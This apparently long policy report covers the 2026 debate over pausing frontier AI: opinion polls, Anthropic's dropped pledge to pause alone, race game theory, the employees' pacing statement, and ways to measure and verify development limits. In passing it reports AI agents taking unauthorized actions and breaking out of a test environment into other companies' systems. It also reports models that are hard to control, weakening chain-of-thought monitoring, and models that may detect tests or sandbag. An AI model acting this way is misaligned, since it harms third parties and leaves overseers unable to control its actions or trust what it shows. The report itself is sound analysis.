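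Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI that included both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks, and they rated a list of benefits and risks, including human extinction. The wording covers both sides, but people who have just considered extinction may be more cautious.

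The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the findings when he said that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". Only 5 percent wanted companies to develop superintelligence as quickly as possible, but about 11 percent more were content to leave it to normal business processes, and others were undecided.

The pollster also found that people who scored higher on a quiz about current AI abilities were more worried. Among the highest scorers, 79 percent considered possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the lowest scorers. But worried people were likely to score well, because the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development.

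Polls with other sponsors found similar unease in 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents held that view in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found in September that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

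Support for an outright ban is harder to measure. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), more than two-thirds of voters favored a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In October, Bryson Gillette found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it.

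These polls are good evidence that AI companies do not have the American public's consent to build superintelligence as fast as they can. They are weaker evidence that Americans have chosen a ban, because answering a survey commits respondents to nothing and few will have weighed a long delay against the cures it might postpone. The polls also leave out the roughly 96 percent of people who live outside the United States.

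The 2025 figures also suggest how opinion might change if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. About 30 percent of respondents thought that nobody should ever build it. Another 34 percent wanted proof of safety first, and 16 percent already accepted development under current conditions. With that proof, about half of Americans might accept development. The statement does not specify whether half would count as strong public support.

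## Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause alone

The signatories of the 2025 statement want to ban companies from building superintelligence. In September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause its own training whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, even if its competitors carried on. It withdrew the pledge in February 2026, arguing that a lab that pauses alone could make the world less safe.

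### The original promise

Anthropic (2023) made the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, sets out the safeguards a company needs before it trains or releases a model with certain dangerous capabilities. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

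Anthropic planned to catch a dangerous model before it finished training. It would test for the next level's capabilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and it aimed to have models trigger the tests at about a sixth of the effective compute at which they would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for instance, it would trigger the tests at 100. A model that didn't trigger them at 90 units would be tested again by 360, well below 600. If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic had to stop training until they were. If the model was already dangerous, staff would lock down its weights and managers would consider deleting them.

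The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. It ruled out the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. The main exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's safety proposals, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

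By May 2025, Anthropic had restored the exception in a footnote. It still promised to halt training if its security fell short, but it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since its own models would then add little to the total risk. In that case, it would acknowledge the total risk and press the US government to regulate.

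### What changed in February 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a Time interview quoted by PC Gamer, Kaplan said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

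Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons. First, tests often can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models exist before the results arrive. Second, governments have moved slowly on AI safety. Third, one company may be unable to put in place some of the safeguards for higher levels alone. The research organization RAND concluded that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

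The difficulty of testing models is a poor reason to drop the pledge, because a company that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can pause until it finds out. The security argument is much stronger. If Anthropic needed a government's help to meet its own security standard and the government refused, a pause begun as a precaution could last indefinitely.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

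| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
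| Several labs are level and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other three and describes the kind of race that Anthropic says it is worried about. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

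In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz regrets the loss of hard commitments but gives Anthropic credit for admitting it. He considers it more honest to break a commitment officially than to break it silently later.

### A pause for everyone

A little over three months later, Anthropic asked for a way for AI labs to pause together. In an essay of June 4, 2026, *When AI Builds Itself*, it warned that AI might soon design and train its own successors, which could make it harder for people to keep control. It said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic's condition was that several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The company planned to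 discuss the idea with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI firms, according to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026).

An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations called this an extremely complex form of arms control and argued that the race can't slow down. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the call came only days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its public offering. A company risks little by calling for a pause that depends on everyone else. Still, a company that only wanted to please investors would hardly choose that week to suggest that it might have to stop.

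Anthropic took a similar position in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz reads as accepting limits on speed only if they apply to the whole industry. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes the company's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet according to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Anthropic pitched recursive self-improvement to the same investors as a core advantage. The warning and the pitch can both be true, because a method that speeds up research could be profitable and dangerous. But companies list risks in a prospectus partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, so the warning is weaker evidence of Anthropic's intentions than a promise to delay would be.

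### A game with two labs

Whether one company can usefully slow down alone depends partly on how dangerous the race is. Two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to race or slow down without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are invented and stand for everything the managers care about, including profit and their own survival.

| What the labs do | Moderate danger | High danger |
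|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races and the other slows | 8 for the racer, −2 for the other | 4 for the racer, −6 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | −3 each |

With moderate danger, the labs are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Racing gets Alder 8 instead of 5 if Birch slows, and 1 instead of −2 if Birch races. The same is true for Birch, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both slowed.

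When the danger is high, a lab that races while the other slows gets only 4, because it may destroy itself too. If Birch slows, Alder now does better by slowing as well, which gets it 5. It is therefore stable for both labs to slow, since neither gains by racing instead. But it is also stable for both to race, because a lab that slowed alone would fall from −3 to −6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

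Alder's managers may not know which game they are in. Slowing gains them one point if the danger is high and Birch also slows, and costs them three points in every other case. They should therefore slow only if

chance that the danger is high and Birch slows > 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%

If they are 90 percent sure that the danger is high, and 80 percent sure that Birch would slow in that case, the chance that both are true is 72 percent and they race. If a credible agreement made them 95 percent sure that Birch would slow, the chance would rise to 85.5 percent and they would slow too. Two labs can therefore keep racing even when people at both fear the danger, because neither lab trusts the other.

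So far the game supports Anthropic's decision, since a lab never gains by slowing alone. But that depends on the table's assumption that Alder does worse by slowing alone than by racing against Birch. If a second racer made a catastrophe much more likely, both labs might get −8 when they race. Alder would then do better to slow even if Birch raced, because it would get −6 instead. Much of the argument about Anthropic is about whether slowing alone is worse than joining the race.

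The game also repeats, because the labs release new models every few months. If the danger is moderate, Alder could slow for as long as Birch does and race forever once Birch cheats. Birch would gain three points in the round when it cheated and lose four in every later round, so it would benefit from cheating only if its managers cared little about the future. This strategy requires each lab to see what the other is doing, which the employees' proposals of 2026 are meant to make possible. It also requires later rounds in which to retaliate. If the first lab to achieve recursive self-improvement gains a lead that nobody can close, the threat to retaliate won't deter cheating in the round that decides the race.

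### How much safety a lead can buy

Labs can also be more or less careful while they race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Skimping on safety can add as much as one unit to its capability, and the team with the highest total builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that the AI doesn't cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind which team wins as long as the AI is safe, and 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

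If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can afford

safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

A leader that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of only 0.3 when enmity is 1, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. When enmity is 0.5, it can choose 0.6. The second team would then have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3 to overtake the leader, so winning would be worth at most 0.3 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by cutting its safety.

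More teams usually make the outcome worse because they shrink the lead. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the leader's average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. When enmity is 1, the average chance of avoiding disaster also falls from 1/3 to 1/6. This counts against founding another frontier lab to make AI safer, although the model assumes that all teams are equally conscientious, whereas Anthropic says it is more conscientious than the others. The model does support Anthropic's remaining promise to use a clear lead for safety.

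Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to take a risk. Labs that want to slow down together therefore need limits, not just openness about their progress.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that the arms-race picture fits AI. In *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), she points out that a country can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, whereas the winner of an AI race might be the AI. She compares the labs to people on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where someone who sprints because a neighbor might do so could drown everyone. Whether racing makes sense depends on facts such as how much extra time would improve safety, how much one lab's care protects the others, and how bad it is to come second. Grace is right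 that people often call AI a race and then skip these questions. Her argument means that Anthropic can't justify racing simply by pointing to a rival, though it doesn't prove that stopping alone would help.

### The critics inside and outside

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a series of posts quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He accused both of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

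Coxon left ten weeks before the public offering and probably gave up unvested shares, so he very likely meant what he wrote. Hubinger had even less to gain by agreeing in public, but Hubinger stayed. In the game, two people who agree about the danger can still choose differently if they disagree about whether Anthropic's presence makes the race more dangerous.

Resignations over safety have not always slowed the race. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. The founders then created another competitor. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in 2024 over its priorities and soon joined Anthropic. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon instead joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

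On November 18, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company".

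The charge of racing is hard to deny, but "quietly" is an unfair description of the February 2026 change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. The signatories also disagree about what Anthropic should do. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that some of them want AI built as fast as possible. These signatories may object to Anthropic's power or lobbying without wanting it to pause. The statement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic has lost trust than that it should pause alone.

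In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone's life because a competitor would build it less safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to end the race. He complains that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans.

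Many employees share some of these worries. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far stronger than their public ones, and that staff had found them hard to control in tests. Some employees thought this could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. If internal models can be unsafe, delaying a release addresses only part of the danger, whereas the old pledge to pause covered training too.

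### Anthropic's case

Anthropic can point to things it has changed by being at the frontier. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says the policy also led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that some competitors have introduced similar filters. A lab with weaker models might have had less influence.

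It also argues that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers appear only in them. This is plausible, but it is a stronger reason to have such models than to rush to build the next one. A lab that paused could still study its strongest model, and would have much of its research compute free to do so. Its findings would become less relevant only as competitors' models moved further ahead.

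How soon that happened would depend on Anthropic's lead. Suppose it is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year. If the rival continues at the same speed, it catches up after three months, so the pause delays the frontier by three months and another developer has the strongest models for the other nine. The delay would be longer if rivals depend on Anthropic's work. Outsiders suspect that some customers copy its models, and researchers take its methods to other labs. If a rival owed a fifth of its progress to these sources, twelve months of progress would take it fifteen months without them.

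Money is a less convincing reason not to stop. Anthropic has enough cash to cover a year's delay, though its share price would probably fall sharply. Its first policy required it to plan its finances for a pause, and it has since signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars that make slow growth painful.

### What could settle the argument

The best evidence would come from watching competitors when one lab slows down, and there has been a small test of this. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), by September 1, 2026, Anthropic had paused some training for that reason, and OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic used the time to improve monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where its models train.

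These pauses show that a lab can stop part of its work without waiting for a treaty. They were probably too small to show how rivals would respond to a long one, and they weren't entirely independent. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited them to the employees' letter on pacing, which both companies had endorsed. A clearer test would be a pause of several months at one lab, with outsiders tracking whether the others sped up their training, kept to their plans or slowed down. If the others slowed down, the critics would have a strong case that Anthropic could have led by example. If they sped up and cut their safety testing, Anthropic's fear would look justified.

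Anthropic has promised to delay if it gains a clear lead, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Labs keep their strongest models secret, so Anthropic could be ahead for months without having to act on the promise. It could make the commitment more credible by saying in advance what evidence would count and letting outside reviewers decide whether that evidence exists.

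Anthropic's lobbying is another test, since a company that stays in the race only because it can't stop alone should want a law that stops everyone. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of working to weaken safety bills. In October someone leaked a draft federal bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new to turn into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people take a circulated bill as a statement of what its sponsor wants. Cimino's explanation was reasonable in October, a few weeks after Amodei's essay, but it will be less reasonable if Anthropic's next draft also leaves out pacing.

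## The 2026 lab employees' statement on pacing AI development

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic and its competitors published *Pacing the Frontier*, a three-paragraph statement. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people can understand or control. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop one.

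### What the signatories want

The employees want governments and companies to work out in advance how to measure the speed of AI development, how to check one another's measurements and who would decide on a limit. Fin Moorhouse of Google DeepMind compared these tools to the control rods that scientists built before they tested the first nuclear reactor. The employees don't ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

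Many readers missed the distinction. An opinion article in Deseret News, which quotes Moorhouse approvingly, says the signatories want to slow AI down until people can control it. Some do, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a comment beside his signature that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". But someone who thinks a slowdown will never be necessary could sign the same text as a precaution.

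Nate Soares thinks the statement's wording hides how bad the situation is. In comments Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, he objects to the opening claim that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes. Mowshowitz agrees about the danger but thinks a blunter text would have lost important signatures. Mowshowitz is probably right, since both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language.

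### Who signed

The table gives the count on the first evening and each company's share of staff, which Andrew Trask calculated from LinkedIn headcounts. The figure for Meta comes from a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list saved earlier that day.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff | Some senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
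| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | 62 | not calculated | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice president for AI research |

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, also signed, and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Ilya Sutskever among the signers. Mowshowitz noticed that nobody from Musk's xAI seemed to have signed on the first day, but two days later Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral among the signers' employers.

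The percentages understate support among researchers, because the headcounts include sales, legal and office staff. Some non-research staff also signed, including a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic. Nearly a quarter of the first 1,134 signers withheld their names. The list is much stronger evidence of what senior scientists think, since many of them signed publicly, than of what the typical employee thinks, since the typical employee did not sign.

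### From the spring disclosures to Pachocki's essay

Axios reported that three disclosures had alarmed people before the statement appeared. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that people had overlooked for nearly two decades. In June it reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The statement came out a week later, so its organizers had probably started before the breach, but the breach gave hesitant colleagues a reason to sign.

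The US government had meanwhile shown that it could restrict model releases. Nolan reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions followed few published rules and applied only to releases, so a company could keep training stronger models in the meantime.

On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki published an essay, *An Alien Mind*, that went further than the statement. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and committed OpenAI to withholding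 further scaling on its own if necessary. But he doesn't think one company's restraint is enough. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become normal until the industry agrees on shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies would then enforce (AInauten, *An Alien Mind*).

His main worry is about chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI relies heavily on this monitoring, but it is becoming less reliable because models are getting better at shaping what they write and stronger pretrained models can do more of their thinking without writing anything.

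Pachocki also gives a reason to continue, which is that he thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. He hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment. 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary, calls this a contradiction because he would use a system nobody understands to solve the problem of not understanding such systems. The criticism has some force. It would be weaker if people could check the automated researcher's results without trusting it, as they can check a mathematical proof, but much alignment research is harder to check.

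### Counting operations

A limit on the speed of AI development has to apply to something measurable. The compute used in a training run looks like the easiest choice, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran.

A fixed limit on compute loses its effect quickly, however, because labs keep finding methods that need less of it. If methods improve by a factor of six each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the compute needed to reach the same capability after a number of years is

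compute needed = 10^26 ÷ 6^years

A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The table also includes a slower and a faster rate because estimates of this factor vary widely.

| Time from now | Twofold gains a year | Sixfold gains a year | Tenfold gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
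| Three years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 |

If governments forbade training runs above 10^26 operations and efficiency improved sixfold each year, a lab that obeyed the rule could train a model after one year that would have taken 6 × 10^26 operations at the start, and after two years one that would have taken 3.6 × 10^27. To keep capabilities constant, governments would have to cut the limit to a sixth of its previous level every year. Even if they let effective compute double each year, they would have to cut the limit to a third. The 10^24 limit in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would still allow a model that takes 10^26 operations today after about two years and seven months.

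A limit of 10^26 operations might not affect the leading companies. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). California's 2025 law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so many of those models seem to fall outside it.

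A compute limit would probably still slow labs' progress in improving their methods, because they find better methods partly by running large experiments, and some methods help only at large scale. But the size of the slowdown is unclear, and a regulator who guessed wrong would find out only after the models had improved.

### Measuring what the model has learned

Pachocki would measure the result of pretraining instead. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes comparing models by their perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text they have never seen. At each point in the text, software records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then calculates

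loss = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so limiting one also limits the other. A model that always gave the correct token a 41 percent chance would have a loss of about 0.9. At 50 percent, the loss would be about 0.7.

Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss accounts for better pretraining methods. A lab that reached the limit with a sixth of the compute would still have to stop at the same loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who for this reason called perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

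OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. A reduction of 0.1 used to take four and a half years and now takes less than eight months. OpenAI measured the losses on its own code, so some of the acceleration could come from a greater emphasis on code in training. But the change is large, and the statement's signatories were worried about this kind of acceleration.

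Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but he can't say what they will be. Under his plan for common limits, labs could go further once they had, for example, a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring.

Kaplan answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes with figures. He argued that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, and that labs can change the loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. He also argued that a limit on pretraining loss would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger.

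| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) makes the same point using the similar losses of GPT-4o and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses, although their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

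Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's software splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, but the second splits it into 30 percent more tokens. If the first model's loss is 0.90 per token, the second's is 0.69. The second would seem to have entered Pachocki's danger zone without being more capable. Auditors could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, as long as every lab used the same test text.

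Cheating would be harder to rule out. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that labs would keep discovering better methods without using them, and that capabilities would jump when the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still favor the proposal, because even a temporary limit provides more time and others could improve the rule later.

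Direct tests of capability avoid some of these problems, since they cover reinforcement learning too. But they give labs a reason to make a model look weak, and a model may detect that it is being tested. Kaplan therefore wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He has offered to share data with OpenAI and others.

Any measure would have to cover models that nobody outside the lab has used. Anthropic's curve includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the last is well ahead of anything the company sells. A limit that applied only at release would have missed all three.

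### How much of the research AI does

The signatories are most worried about automated research, so the share of research done by AI might be the best early warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

OpenAI has published a related figure. On the day of Pachocki's essay, it reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. That would make agents responsible for 76 percent of all workdays. If those tasks took no time at all and people worked on the rest at their old speed, research would go about four times as fast:

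1 ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 4.2

The real gain is probably much smaller, because agents may do work that nobody would have bothered with before, and experiments still have to wait for chips. Fortune (2026) reports that a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and that researchers handed over very little of the high-level planning. Planning may be the better thing to track, because a count of workdays will be a poor measure of whether people or agents are in charge once agents choose the experiments as well as run them.

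### Checking on a competitor

A lab that agrees to a limit has to believe its rivals are keeping to it. An outside evaluator can check a lab's confidential records and report whether it is complying, without giving competitors the details.

METR tried something close to this when it examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, especially for anyone who wants to slow the race, but without the evidence OpenAI would have to take METR's word for the result. METR reported which findings depended on the missing evidence and acknowledged that much of that evidence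 was open to more than one interpretation.

Anthropic now plans to place evaluators from several organizations permanently inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Two evaluators who reached the same conclusion separately would be more convincing than one, and permanent evaluators would be harder to mislead than visiting ones. The evaluators would need independent funding and protection from being dismissed for unwelcome reports.

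If the agreement limited research compute, as Dean and Larsen propose, evaluators would also have to decide what counts as research on capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore activities that use very little compute. Under a looser rule, a lab allowed to use 20 percent of its compute on capabilities could pass off another 10 percent as safety research, and so use 50 percent more than the agreement permits. But a rule that counted all safety research as capabilities work would discourage the research that a slowdown is supposed to make time for.

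### Checking on another country

Governments trust each other less and have more to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes several layers of checks, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and ways for employees to report violations. The layers are largely independent, so a government that defeated one might still be caught by another, but many of the technical layers need further development.

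Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data center and measure the building's power, but they also have to know what kind of work the chips are doing. At a quarter of their peak speed, 100,000 chips of the kind that Alder rented could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 46 days. The same chips could also spend those 46 days answering customers' questions.

One way to find out is to make the operator record every job and save snapshots along the way. Inspectors then pick some stretches of chip time at random and run them again in a secure facility. If the results don't match, the record is false. Suppose that a secret training run takes up 10 percent of the stretches. If the inspectors check 30 of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

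1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If the secret run takes up only 1 percent, the chance of catching it is 26 percent, and inspectors would have to check about 300 stretches to raise that to 95 percent. This works only if they know about all the chips. Devices that monitor the network can also help, because chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that answer separate requests. That difference is less clear with reinforcement learning, since most of it is inference.

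A secret data center is a bigger problem, and better algorithms would make one harder to detect. After two years of sixfold annual gains, about 2,800 chips could do in 46 days what took 100,000 at the start. A facility of that size uses a few megawatts and could be hidden among ordinary data centers. Governments would therefore need to track chips from the factory. An agreement that was easy to verify in its first year might be much harder to verify in its third unless it also slowed research into better algorithms.

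### Would China stop?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause two days after Pachocki's essay. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. This is a good argument against a pause by the United States alone, but the signatories asked for an international effort. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and one of the signatories, thinks the United States and China would be enough to start with.

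China might still refuse. A commentary in 虎嗅网 argues that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down. It describes international coordination, outside audits and binding standards as ways to lock in the leaders' position by law, and urges China to keep its own pace. The commentary is not an official Chinese position, but its reasoning mirrors Bessent's. Each side expects the other to use a slowdown to get ahead, as in the game with two labs.

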